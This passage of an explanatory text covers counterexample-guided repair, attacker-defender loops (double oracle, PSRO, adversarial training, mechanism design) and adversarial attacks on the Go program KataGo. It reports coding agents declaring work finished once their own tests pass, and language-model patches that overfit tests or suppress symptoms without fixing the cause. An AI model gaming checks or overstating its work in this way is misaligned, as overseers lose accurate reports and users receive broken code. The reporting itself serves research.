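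The same method can prove that a repair is as simple as possible. If a solver has found an answer with one "if" and Nope proves that none exists without an "if", nobody needs to look for a simpler one. If the original task is impossible, someone has to extend the grammar or relax the specification, but the proof does not show which of the two is right.

### A search that misses the fault

All 34 ACAS Xu networks in the repair experiment violated their requirement, but the falsifier BIM generally failed to find a counterexample for them. A loop that used only BIM would have accepted most of these networks unrepaired. Yet BIM had been the best choice for the digit-recognition networks, so a falsifier's success on one kind of system is weak evidence about its performance on another.

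Random tests have a similar limit. If a rule set fails on one case in 10,000, then 1,000 random cases will miss the fault about 90% of the time. An attacker who looks for the fault deliberately may still find it quickly.

Coding agents, which are language models that change software on request, often search for faults by writing their own tests. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten such agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 chains of 20 requests. Each request built on the code left by the previous one, and hidden tests checked the code without the agent seeing the results. The agents tended to report their work as finished once their own tests passed, but passing those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. When some of the models had to judge whether finished code was correct, they were right 53% of the time.

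The agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. A request failed about twice as often when the code it built on was already broken, which suggests that one mistake leads to another. The drop from 95% to 51% does not show this by itself, because independent failures at a rate of 5% would leave only 36% of chains without a failure.

Outside feedback helped. When the agents were told only that a request had failed and got one chance to repair it, they corrected between a tenth and a third of their mistakes. Also telling them the name of the failing test raised this to between a quarter and a half. When they were told after every failed request that it had failed, but not which test, they completed 59% of the chains instead of 51%.

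If a verifier is available, the remedy is to use it for the final search, as in the experiments with falsifiers. If not, the operator can at least run several different falsifiers and test each on a candidate with a known fault. Such a test on the ACAS Xu networks would have exposed BIM's weakness.

### A patch that breaks something else

A patch can correct every stored counterexample and still damage behaviour that none of them covers. Program repair researchers call this *overfitting*. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured it with 998 faulty versions of six small programs, written by students in a first programming course. Each program had two independent test sets. The instructor wrote one from the assignment, and a tool generated most of the other to exercise every branch of a correct solution.

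The repair tools GenProg and TrpAutoRepair used the instructor's tests to search for patches. GenProg combines and mutates promising patches, while TrpAutoRepair tries random single edits. Each found at least one patch for nearly 60% of the programs it tried to repair. A patch had to pass every test used in the search, but for both tools the median patch passed only 75% of the other set of tests, which the search had not used. For programs that already passed most tests, the tools were at least as likely to break something as to fix something.

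Patches were better when the tests covered more of the program, and when the tests came from the instructor rather than the test generator. Removing unnecessary parts of a patch did not reduce overfitting, and combining several patches helped only slightly. The students' own repairs overfitted about as much as the tools'. The experiment used very short programs, so it does not show how often overfitting occurs in large ones. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports a later test on 224 faults from real projects, in which generating extra tests could change the patch but was not effective at turning incorrect patches into correct ones.

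Language models have the same difficulty. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) used 449 problem reports from open-source Python projects. For each report, a model wrote a patch and a test, then revised one or both if the patch failed the test. The study then ran the developers' hidden tests on the patches that passed.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
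|---|---|---|
| First patches that passed the generated test | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the hidden checks | 21.8% | 33.0% |
| Further patches that passed after revision | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, failed the hidden checks | 63.6% | 59.1% |

Most of the patches that passed only after revision were wrong. They were for problems on which the first attempt had failed, so those problems were probably harder. For Claude, revision produced a net gain of only five solved problems, because two patches that had been correct became wrong. Telling the model only whether the test passed, without showing it the test, did not clearly reduce overfitting.

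One report concerned a web page that displayed the value {"foo": "bar"} with the wrong quotation marks. The generated test used only this value. With the revised patch, the page displayed it correctly but showed a placeholder for any value it could not convert to the standard format. The patch failed the developers' tests, which included such a value and required the page to display it.

In a separate trial, Ahmed and colleagues used the developers' tests for the revisions. Of the patches that passed those tests, 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke older behaviour. Better tests thus removed much of the problem, but not all. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

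Newer agents still break things that worked. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, a request caused a previously passing test to fail in 23% to 43% of the chains, depending on the agent. The broken test usually belonged to one of the agent's own earlier requests. Feedback raised the share of chains with a broken test by three to nine percentage points because it added a round of repairs.

Some overfitted patches suppress the symptom without fixing the cause. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) describes such patches for crashes in an operating system's kernel. Some return early from the function to avoid the check that would detect the fault. Others overwrite a bad value with a valid one, which hides the error. A third kind prevents the crash but leaves other parts of the system in an inconsistent state.

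Repairs to security faults often fail in a similar way. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) studies software that acts on a language model's output, and reports that on average 72.3% of the generated patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests, but not both. In one case, a database ran commands written by a language model, and a malicious command could create files. Agents tried to block the attack by looking for certain words in the commands. The developers instead made the database refuse the dangerous action, however the command was worded, while still allowing ordinary reads.

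Overfitting also makes repair tools look better than they are. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) warns that success rates on SWE-Bench, a widely used collection of programming problems, may be too high because they count patches that pass the tests but are wrong. Tests that were not used in the repair give a fairer estimate.

The defender should also rerun the old tests affected by a change. Many repair tools let a language model select these tests. According to *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a good patch may then fail an irrelevant test, or a bad patch may pass because a relevant test was left out. *TDAD* (2026) instead uses a map of which tests depend on which code. With this check, an agent solved 29% of its problems, down from 31%, and submitted no patch for 26%, up from 14%. A defender who would rather keep a known fault than risk a new one may still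 consider the check worthwhile.

Low test coverage can be a warning. In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, the generated test ran an average of 95% of the changed lines in Claude's correct patches and 90% in the overfitted ones. The difference is too small to identify a bad patch reliably, but lines that no test has run are worth checking.

### A wrong specification

Even a perfect verifier can only compare a candidate with the specification it has. Suppose a company's specification blocks all guest requests for confidential data, but its external auditors use guest accounts and need that data. Any rule that admits the auditors violates the specification. When the attacker finds this violation, the defender locks the auditors out, and a better attacker only makes this outcome more certain.

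A specification can also require too little. The ACAS Xu requirement in the repair experiment is that when another aircraft is distant and slow, "clear of conflict" (staying on course) must not be the least recommended of the five options. A network that always recommended staying on course, even just before a collision, would meet this requirement. Boetius and colleagues discouraged such repairs by penalizing changes to the original network's output. This preserves what the original did well, along with any other mistakes it made.

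If a program generates the specification, a disagreement may come from an error in the specification. In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, the model could change either its patch or its test. Claude changed only the patch in 18 of its 22 successful revisions and only the test in three. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the models revise as if the tests were mostly right. They did not determine how many of the wrong patches resulted from faulty tests.

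One remedy is to state the requirement twice, from different sources, and examine the differences. Cuadron and Gupta had a language model write a description of each request, mainly from the developers' tests. Two models then tried to fulfil the requests from the descriptions alone, and together they solved 78%. The researchers checked the unsolved requests for behaviour that the tests required but the description did not mention. Three different models also had to agree on the final wording. Comparing the tests and the description can reveal omissions and contradictions, but not mistakes that both share. To find shared mistakes, the people the rules will affect have to judge concrete cases, including some on which the specification and the current rules agree.

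### Telling the failures apart

The table lists signs that an operator can look for and a check for each.

| Sign | Probable cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections keep shrinking | The attacker returns minor violations | Search for the worst violation and see whether it is still large |
| Counterexamples and parameters keep growing | The inputs have no limit | Set a limit and see whether the loop ends |
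| Candidates keep getting longer | No candidate is correct | Try to prove that none fits the stored cases |
| A rejected candidate returns | The defender has lost or ignored old cases | Replay every stored case |
| The loop stops, but another attacker finds a violation | The search was incomplete | Run the original attacker on this fault |
| A case that used to be right is now wrong | The patch overfits | Compare the old and new rules on separate cases |
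| People reject a decision that the specification requires | The specification is wrong | Ask for rulings on similar cases |

None of these signs is conclusive. Candidates may grow longer because the correct one is long. A rejected candidate can also return when both sides keep changing their strategies, as can happen when the attacker learns.

When a finished rule set makes a wrong decision, the operator can first check whether the specification allows it. If it does, the specification needs to change, and further searching with the old one will not help. If the specification forbids the decision, the attacker missed a violation. The operator can then run the rule set from before the last patch on the same case to see whether the patch caused the fault. A test suite alone is not enough for the first check, because it gives the correct decision only for the cases it contains. For any other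 case, the operator has to go back to the requirement that the tests were meant to represent.

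## When the attacker is a learning agent

Most of the attackers so far apply the same search to every candidate. A learning agent improves its search through trial and error. It has a *policy*, often a neural network, that chooses an action in each situation, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn more reward. If the reward is for breaking the defender's rules, the trained policy is an attack, and every run in which it succeeds is a counterexample.

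### What training returns

Let V(r, x) be the defender's payoff when candidate r faces attack x. The attacker's *best response* to r is the attack that makes V(r, x) as small as possible. A verifier that searches for the worst case returns exactly this attack. Training returns some attack x′, for which one knows only that

V(r, x′) ≥ min V(r, x), taken over all attacks x

The trained attacker is therefore a falsifier. If it wins 3% of its games, the best attack wins at least 3% and possibly all of them. If it wins none, the defence may be strong, the training may have been too short, or the reward may not have reflected progress until the attack was complete.

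A learning attacker can also continue training after each patch, so it has already learned the old rules and adapts to the new ones. *Rational Verification in Repeated Security Games* (Phetmanee, Sevegnani and Andrei) describes the same pattern among human attackers, who often switch to another method when a vendor closes a security hole. The paper models this as a game of several rounds. The defender moves first each round, and the attacker sees that move before responding.

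In the simplest example, the attacker must trick a user into visiting a malicious site in round 1, which works 40% of the time, and then exploit a browser fault in round 2, which works 75% of the time. The defender loses 200 if the attacker breaks in, and 3 for each round it blocks malicious sites. The table adds a third defender, who blocks in round 2 regardless of what happened in round 1.

| Defender | Expected cost |
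|---|---|
| Never blocks | 0.4 × 0.75 × 200 = 60 |
| Blocks in round 2 if the trick worked | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |
| Always blocks in round 2 | 3 |

Phetmanee and colleagues compare the first two rows and attribute the difference to adapting. But the third row shows that most of the saving comes from blocking at all, and only 1.8 from watching the attacker. The example assumes that blocking always works and that the defender notices when the trick has succeeded. Their method computes exact best responses for the attacker, which is feasible in a model with nine kinds of state but not for most systems people would want to attack with a trained policy.

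### Answering only the latest opponent

Even exact best responses can fail to converge if each side answers only the other's latest strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the defender opens with rock and the attacker answers with paper. The defender then changes to scissors, the attacker to rock, the defender to paper, and the attacker to scissors. The defender returns to rock, and the cycle can repeat forever.

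A rising success rate against the latest opponent is not evidence of progress against opponents in general. When each side in rock-paper-scissors adopts whatever beats the other's current strategy, both appear to be improving, but a defender who always plays scissors is as easy to beat as one who always plays rock.

Storing old attacks ends the cycle but does not produce a winner. Suppose a CEGIS defender must find a rock-paper-scissors move that never loses. It tries rock, which loses to paper, and then scissors, which loses to rock. Only paper loses to neither stored attack, but it loses to scissors. Every move loses to one of the three stored attacks, so the loop correctly reports failure.

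### The double oracle algorithm

Good rock-paper-scissors players choose their moves at random. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each move. In a *zero-sum game*, where one side gains what the other loses, the best mixed strategy can be computed from the table of payoffs, but the whole table may be too large to write down. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) uses the double oracle algorithm to avoid writing it out. An oracle is a procedure that computes a best response to a given mixed strategy.

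1. Each side starts with a list containing one strategy.
2. A linear program solves the restricted game, in which each side may mix only the strategies on its own list. This gives a mixture p for the defender and a mixture q for the attacker.
3. Each side's oracle searches all strategies for a best response to the other side's mixture and adds it to the list.
4. If both responses were already on the lists, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

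In rock-paper-scissors, with both sides starting from rock, the two lists stay identical:

| Round | Both lists | Solution for both sides | Best response | Value of the game lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | paper | −1 and 1 |
| 2 | rock, paper | paper | scissors | −1 and 1 |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | one third each | any move, all earn 0 | 0 and 0 |

In round 2 neither side plays rock, because paper does better against everything on the lists. But rock stays on the lists, and in round 3 it is needed again to counter scissors. The sides that responded only to the latest opponent had discarded it.

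The last column is calculated from the best responses. The defender's payoff when the attacker plays the best response to p is a lower bound on the value of the game to the defender, because p guarantees at least that much. The defender's payoff from the best response to q is an upper bound, because no strategy does better against q. If a small error is acceptable, the algorithm can stop as soon as the two bounds are close enough.

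For finite games, the algorithm always terminates. Each player's list starts with one strategy, and every round except the last adds at least one strategy to one of the lists. If the defender has m strategies and the attacker has n, the algorithm therefore stops after at most m + n − 1 rounds. The limit for rock-paper-scissors is five rounds, but the algorithm took only three because both lists grew at the same time.

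The result is also correct. Let v be the value of the last restricted game. Since p solves that game, no attack on the attacker's list can hold p below v. When the algorithm stops, the best possible attack against p is on the list, so no attack can hold p below v. By the same argument, no defender strategy earns more than v against q. Neither side can gain by changing strategy, so p and q are an equilibrium of the full game.

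If the lists end up containing every strategy, the algorithm is slower than solving the game directly. McMahan and colleagues expected this to be rare and tested the algorithm on a problem in which a robot must cross a room while an adversary places hidden sensors. The robot's strategies are routes, and there are far too many to list. But finding the best route against a mixture of sensor placements is an ordinary shortest-path problem in which each square's cost is averaged over the placements.

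| Grid | Sensor placements | Rounds | Double oracle (s) | One linear program (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 15 | 1.9 | 56.8 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 47 | 8.4 | 104.2 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 30 | 18.3 | 8,713.0 |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | 15 | 41.1 | not tried |

The 8,713 seconds are partly due to the computer running short of memory. In one of the solved rooms, the adversary could choose from 32 placements and gave 99% of the probability to four of them, so a small part of a large game can be enough to solve it.

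### One candidate or a mixture

CEGIS looks for one candidate that withstands every attack, while double oracle may return a mixture of candidates that each fail against some attack. To compare them, let V(r, x) be 0 if r meets the specification on case x and −1 if r violates it. The value of the game is then minus the probability of a violation when both sides play as well as they can.

If the value is 0, every candidate that the defender's mixture uses is correct, because a violation by any of them would make the average negative. The defender gains nothing by mixing and can pick any one of them. If a finite game has a negative value, no candidate is correct. CEGIS then reports failure, and double oracle returns the mixture that fails least often.

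Suppose a building has two doors and one guard. A rule that posts the guard at the front fails if the intruder uses the back, and the reverse rule fails if the intruder uses the front. CEGIS stops after two counterexamples without finding a rule that works. Double oracle produces a strategy of choosing the guard's door by coin toss every night, which catches half of the intruders.

Whether stopping half of all attempts is enough depends on the specification. It may be enough for a ticket inspection, since a fine can make up for the passengers who slip through. But it is useless for a login protocol if the attacker can try again.

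A mixture also helps only if the attacker cannot see which candidate the defender has drawn. With fixed candidates, it matters a great deal who moves first. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the order stops mattering with mixtures, so the defender can announce the probabilities in advance and lose nothing. McMahan and colleagues likewise assume that the robot cannot detect the sensors, and warn that their routes are not optimal if it can. A regulator can publish how often it audits, but has to keep secret whom it will audit next.

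### Policies instead of exact responses

No shortest-path program can compute the best response in a video game or a negotiation. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot et al., 2017) therefore uses reinforcement learning as the oracle, in a method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO).

1. Each player starts with one policy that acts at random.
2. The policies play each other in simulation, and the average results fill a payoff table.
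3. A procedure called the meta-solver turns the table into a probability for each policy.
4. Each player trains a new policy against opponents drawn from the other players' mixtures and adds it to the set. Then the loop returns to step 2.

Training in step 4 is possible because the opponents stay fixed. This makes them part of the environment, so any method for training a single agent will work.

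The meta-solver determines which mix of opponents the new policy trains against. If it puts all the probability on the latest policy, PSRO trains each new policy only against the one before it, and this loop cycles in rock-paper-scissors. If it gives every past policy equal weight, PSRO resembles fictitious play, in which each side responds to the other's average behaviour. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that with exact responses this average approaches an equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game. If the meta-solver computes an equilibrium of the payoff table, PSRO is double oracle with trained responses instead of exact ones.

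The table shows what is left of the earlier guarantees in that last case.

| | Exact best responses | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that beats the defender | Real | Real, apart from chance in the simulations |
| The least that the defender's mixture earns | Proved in every round | An estimate, which may be too high |
| When the loop ends | After at most m + n − 1 rounds | When training no longer finds an improvement, or the budget runs out |
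| The final mixtures | An equilibrium | An equilibrium up to the error in the responses |

Suppose every trained policy comes within ε of a best response, the payoff table is exact, and the loop stops because neither side's new policy does better than the current value v. Then even the best attack cannot push the defender's payoff below v − ε, and the defender cannot gain more than ε by changing its policy. But training a neural network does not normally provide a value for ε, because calculating how far a policy is from the best response requires the best response itself or a bound on its payoff.

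Rock-paper-scissors shows how misleading the result can be when ε is unknown. Suppose the attacker's training never discovers scissors, while the defender's training works perfectly. After two rounds, the defender's list holds all three moves and the attacker's holds only rock and paper. The defender's best mixture in this restricted game is to play paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third. This scores 1/3 on average against either rock or paper. Further training finds nothing better for either side, so the loop stops.

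The defender now seems to be winning, but its mixture earns −2/3 against scissors, where equal probabilities would guarantee 0. The defender has learned to rely on the attacker not playing scissors. Running the loop for longer will not reveal this, but training a new attacker against the finished defence, from a different starting point, might.

A learning attacker also affects termination. Two training runs rarely produce the same network, so a new policy is almost never "already on the list", even if it plays just like an old one. A computer can represent only finitely many networks, but the number is so large that the bound m + n − 1 is useless in practice.

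Filling in the table also takes many games. Measuring a win rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes up to 2,500 games, so 20 policies on each side require about a million games for their 400 pairings. A third player with 20 policies would raise the number of combinations to 8,000.

*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the amount of play that the method needs for training. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) develops the method for the kind of game that the double oracle proof covers. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to write policies as readable code. A solver can sometimes check a short program when it cannot check a large network, so using code could restore some of the ability to check policies that is lost with training.

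### Adversarial training

Image classifiers can fail when someone changes a picture so slightly that people do not notice. Adversarial training tries to prevent this by training the network on such pictures. It looks for network parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of the average, over all examples (x, y), of max L(θ, x + δ, y), taken over all allowed changes δ

where x is a picture, y its correct label and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker chooses δ after seeing θ, as in the game between candidate and counterexample. Training repeats two moves:

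1. For each picture in a small batch, the attacker takes a few steps in the direction that raises the loss, without exceeding the limit on δ.
2. The defender adjusts θ slightly to lower the loss on the changed pictures, then moves on to the next batch.

Boetius and colleagues class such attacks as falsifiers, because the search can stop at a change that is only locally the worst. They also point out that adversarial training puts the attack into the loss, whereas repair puts it into the constraints. A constraint has to hold for every input, but the average loss can fall while the network still fails on some pictures. Adversarial training also does not store old attacks and relies on finding new ones for every batch.

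Small steps do not by themselves prevent cycling. Take the simplest min–max problem, in which the defender picks a number θ to make θx small and the attacker picks a number x to make it large. The equilibrium is θ = 0 and x = 0. If both move at once by a step of size η, the new values are

θ′ = θ − ηx and x′ = x + ηθ

and adding their squares gives

θ′² + x′² = (1 + η²)(θ² + x²)

The two sides circle the equilibrium and move slightly further away with each step. With η = 0.1, their distance from it doubles in about 140 steps. Adversarial training is less prone to this because the attacker takes several steps for each of the defender's and because δ is bounded. Reliable methods exist for min–max problems that are convex in the defender's variables and concave in the attacker's, but a neural network's loss is neither.

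Gradient masking is similar to the blind spot in rock-paper-scissors. The attacker follows the slope of the loss, but training can make this slope uninformative around the training pictures. The attack then fails even though harmful changes still exist, and an attacker that does not need the slope can find them.

### Repairing an agent with a safety critic

The defender can also be a learning agent. In *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, Boetius and Leue consider an agent that already performs its task but sometimes enters an unsafe state. A counterexample is a starting state from which the agent's policy leads it to an unsafe state.

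Whether a start is safe depends on everything that follows. Boetius and Leue measure this with

V(s) = min c(sₜ), taken over all steps t of the run that starts in s

where c is negative exactly when a state is unsafe. Suppose a warehouse robot has to stay at least 1 metre from a shelf, and c is its distance minus 1. If its distances during a run are 5, 3, 0.5 and 2 metres, V is −0.5. The robot ends the run at a safe distance, but that does not cancel the violation on the way.

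Repair would ideally change the policy until V is at least zero for every stored counterexample. Each check requires a simulation of the whole run, however, and the run applies the policy over and over, so the gradients that training uses can grow out of control. The proposed remedy is a *safety critic*, a second learned model that estimates V directly from the starting state. The repair then alternates:

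1. Train the critic until it gives a negative score to every stored start from which the current policy really fails.
2. Change the policy to earn as much reward as possible, on condition that the critic gives no stored start a negative score.
3. Test the new policy on the stored starts. If it still fails on any of them, return to step 1.

In step 2 the policy can satisfy the critic without becoming safe, because the critic has learned only from the old policy's failures. Step 3 tests the agent's actual behavior, so an error in the critic adds rounds but does not cause a known failure to be accepted as fixed. An outer loop runs a verifier or falsifier on the repaired agent to find new failures.

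The inner loop may fail to end because the critic may forget the original policy's failures as it learns about the new policy's. The policy can then go back to its original parameters, which the critic no longer rejects. For example, a robot might pass too close to a shelf on the left, switch to passing too close on the right, and then switch back. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data. This removes the cause of this cycle but does not prove that the loop ends. They did not test the method experimentally.

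### Rules for self-interested participants

Unlike the attackers so far, who wanted the rules to fail, participants in an auction or an election only want a good result for themselves, but they will lie if the rules reward it. A *mechanism* is a rule set that determines the outcome, including any payments, from people's reported preferences. It is *strategy-proof* if nobody can gain by lying. Economists usually try to design such mechanisms from scratch. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Incremental Mechanism Design* (2007), propose starting with a naive mechanism and removing its weaknesses step by step.

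Conitzer (2006), in *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation*, explains the approach in detail. A counterexample is a *beneficial manipulation*, which consists of a participant, everyone's true preferences and a false report that gets this participant a better outcome. The loop has four steps:

1. Start with a mechanism that would be ideal if everyone told the truth.
2. Find a set of beneficial manipulations.
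3. Change the outcomes so that these no longer pay. The designer can improve the outcome of telling the truth, worsen the outcome of the lie, or do both.
4. Repeat from step 2.

In Conitzer's smallest example, a seller has one item and a single bidder, who values it at 1, 2 or 3. The naive mechanism charges whatever the bidder bids. A bidder who values the item at 3 can save money by bidding 2, and one who values it at 2 can save money by bidding 1. Suppose the designer considers only these two lies and repairs both at once, using the current prices:

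| | Price for a bid of 1 | Price for a bid of 2 | Price for a bid of 3 | Lie that still pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 instead of 3, and 1 instead of 2 |
| After round 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 instead of 3 |
| After round 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

In round 1, lowering the price to 2 for a bid of 3 would have been enough on its own, but the price for a bid of 2 also fell, which undid that repair. One round would have been enough if the designer had also considered the lie of bidding 1 instead of 3.

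This process must end because the repairs only lower prices. The three prices add up to 6 at the start and cannot add up to less than 3, so at most three rounds can change anything. The result is strategy-proof, but it is not the best such mechanism for the seller. If the three values are equally likely, a fixed price of 2 would bring in 4/3 on average, compared with 1 here. The loop does not find the fixed price because it repairs one lie at a time and does not search for completely different mechanisms.

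With several bidders, the same approach leads to the well-known second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Suppose one bidder values an item at 10 and another at 7, and the winner pays their own bid. The first bidder gains nothing by bidding 10, but gains 3 by bidding 7, assuming that they win ties. To remove the incentive to lie, the mechanism has to leave an honest winner with a gain of at least 3, so the seller gets the most money by charging exactly 7. Repeating this for all possible values gives the second-price auction. Bidders then gain nothing by lying, because the winner's bid does not affect the price. Conitzer proves more generally that, starting from a rule where everyone pays what they bid, one round over all possible lies produces the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which people pay for the loss that their presence causes to others.

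Strategy-proofness can be expensive. Conitzer also considers three people who could share the cost of something they would all use, such as a street light. It costs 9, and they value it at 8, 1 and 6. A first series of repairs lowers the highest payments until the three pay 4, 1 and 4. The repaired rule still rewards some lies. If the second person valued the light at 3, all three would pay 3, but that person could claim to value it at 1, pay 1 and still get the light.

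Further repairs make such lies unattractive and end in equal cost sharing. The light costs 9, so each person would pay 3, and nobody has to pay more than the light is worth to them. If it is worth 8, 1 and 6 to the three people, the second person therefore prevents the purchase, although the light is worth 15 to the group.

The process is not guaranteed to end with a strategy-proof mechanism. Sometimes no outcome removes all the manipulations, and a repair can create new ones. In elections with three or more candidates, no acceptable rule is strategy-proof, so a loop that required one could not succeed. Conitzer and Sandholm report that their approach can produce the rule in which the two leading candidates go to a runoff. This improves on counting only first choices, because supporters of a hopeless candidate can vote for them in the first round and still influence the final choice. Voters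 can still gain by lying in other situations.

Conitzer argues that the remaining manipulations may be tolerable because they are likely to be hard to find, since the designer's program missed them. This argument relies on a falsifier, so it holds only as long as participants cannot search better than the designer, and participants who train their own agents on the published rules may well be able to.

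Conitzer mentions a case in which software agents defeated several repairs. In a 2003 competition, agents managing simulated supply chains bought most of their components on the first day, which the organizers had not intended. The organizers changed the rules for 2004 to discourage this, then made an extreme change during the 2004 competition itself, but neither change worked. Later research suggested that every reasonable setting of a key parameter would have failed, so the organizers had been searching a candidate space that probably contained no solution.

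## What happened when trained attackers met repaired defences

Go is a good test of the loop between attacker and defender because the rules clearly determine who won and the best programs are far stronger than any human. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 × 19 points. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every free point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

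KataGo was the strongest open-source Go program at the time of these experiments. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead. Researchers measure the search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Recent versions are superhuman at about 64 visits or more.

### An attacker that amateurs can beat

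In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network for its response in any position but could not see the network's parameters. According to a follow-up paper by Tseng, McLean and colleagues, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), the attacker won 97% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 72% when it used ten million.

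The attacker loses to amateurs at Go but beats KataGo with a single trick, the *cyclic attack*. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A human in KataGo's place would capture the small group first, which is easy, but KataGo wrongly evaluates the danger to its ring.

### KataGo's own repairs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. They later added positions that online players had found. The network gradually became immune to the original attacker, so researchers trained new attackers against the repaired versions.

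| Attack | KataGo version | Visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic attack | June 2022, unrepaired | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Same attacker, trained further | May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| New cyclic attack | December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Gift attack | December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Cyclic attack with a larger ring | May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |

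In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids this. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

In February 2024, the developer added positions from both December attacks to the training games. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 test games. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker with the larger ring. It still won 56% of its games at 65,536 visits.

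The last column of the table includes the compute used to train the earlier attackers that each new one started from. The further training for the larger ring took 293 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one day's work by one graphics processor. KataGo's May 2024 network had taken about 41,500 GPU-days, so once the earlier attackers existed, the next successful attack needed less than 1% of the compute used to train the network it defeated.

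Wang and colleagues found that attackers needed more compute to gain each percentage point of win rate against a repaired network. They thought that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo might eventually take too much compute to be practical.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Tseng and colleagues then ran the whole loop themselves, starting from the unrepaired KataGo and the original attacker. Each round had two steps:

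1. The defender trained until its win rate against the latest attacker stopped improving. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of this attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.
2. The attacker trained against a frozen copy of the new defender until it won most games at a chosen number of visits or ran out of compute.

In every round, the defender soon beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100%. Its training data still included games from all earlier rounds, and it beat the older attackers too. The two sides therefore did not cycle like the rock-paper-scissors players in the previous section.

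After nine rounds, the latest attacker still won 59% of its games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The attacker had used 26% as much compute as the defender.

The attackers of rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against their defenders when those used 16 or more visits. But the attacker from round 9 could beat all the earlier defenders, including those three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the weaker attackers had got stuck in training, and two of the three had also trained only briefly. Their failures were therefore weak evidence of the defence's strength, but an operator who stopped after one of these rounds might have concluded that the defence was working.

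The repairs also weakened KataGo in ordinary play. The unrepaired version won 66% of its games against the final defender, with 4,096 visits on each side. The researchers had accepted in advance that the repairs might reduce its general strength somewhat.

### A fresh attacker

The attackers in the loop all descended from the same original, and the defender had trained against every one except the last. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another attacker against only the final defender, starting from an early version of the original attacker saved before it had discovered the cyclic attack.

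The fresh attacker still found a cyclic attack and won 81% of its games when the defender searched with 512 visits. It used 5% as much compute as the defender. After 500 GPU-days it was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits, so it learned faster than the original attacker had against the unrepaired KataGo. At 4,096 visits, however, it won only 4%. Another new attacker won 91% at 512 visits and also failed when the defender searched more deeply.

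The 5% figure understates the attack's compute relative to the repair, because it counts all of KataGo's original training as part of the defence. That training took about 21,700 GPU-days, and the nine rounds added about 6,600, including the compute used to train the attackers the defender trained against. The fresh attacker took 1,401 GPU-days, about a fifth of what the rounds added.

Within the loop, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders, so learning to resist a known attack takes comparatively little. The defence still failed because an attacker needs only one variation that it can't handle. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding ways to produce attacks with less compute, so that a defender can train against many more of them. They also suggest methods such as PSRO, or a defence that keeps learning while under attack.

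They also tested whether the weakness came from the type of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge a large ring. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it played at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. An attacker trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, and the original attacker, which had not been trained against it, still won 2.5% at 512.

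This suggests that the weakness comes from learning by self-play, where the opponent has the same blind spots, or from deep learning more generally. The experiment does not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. The attackers also did not face the larger networks that KataGo's developers were starting to release in May 2024, so the results are limited evidence of how today's Go programs would do.

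### Regulations as a reward

The repairs in *SocioHack* are sentences added to a regulation, rather than changes to a network's parameters as in KataGo. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built *SocioHack*, a set of 72 simulated regulatory settings, to study reward hacking, in which a learning system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. They argue that regulations resemble reward functions because regulations define thresholds, exceptions and measurable outcomes but only partly state their purpose.

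The settings fall into three groups:

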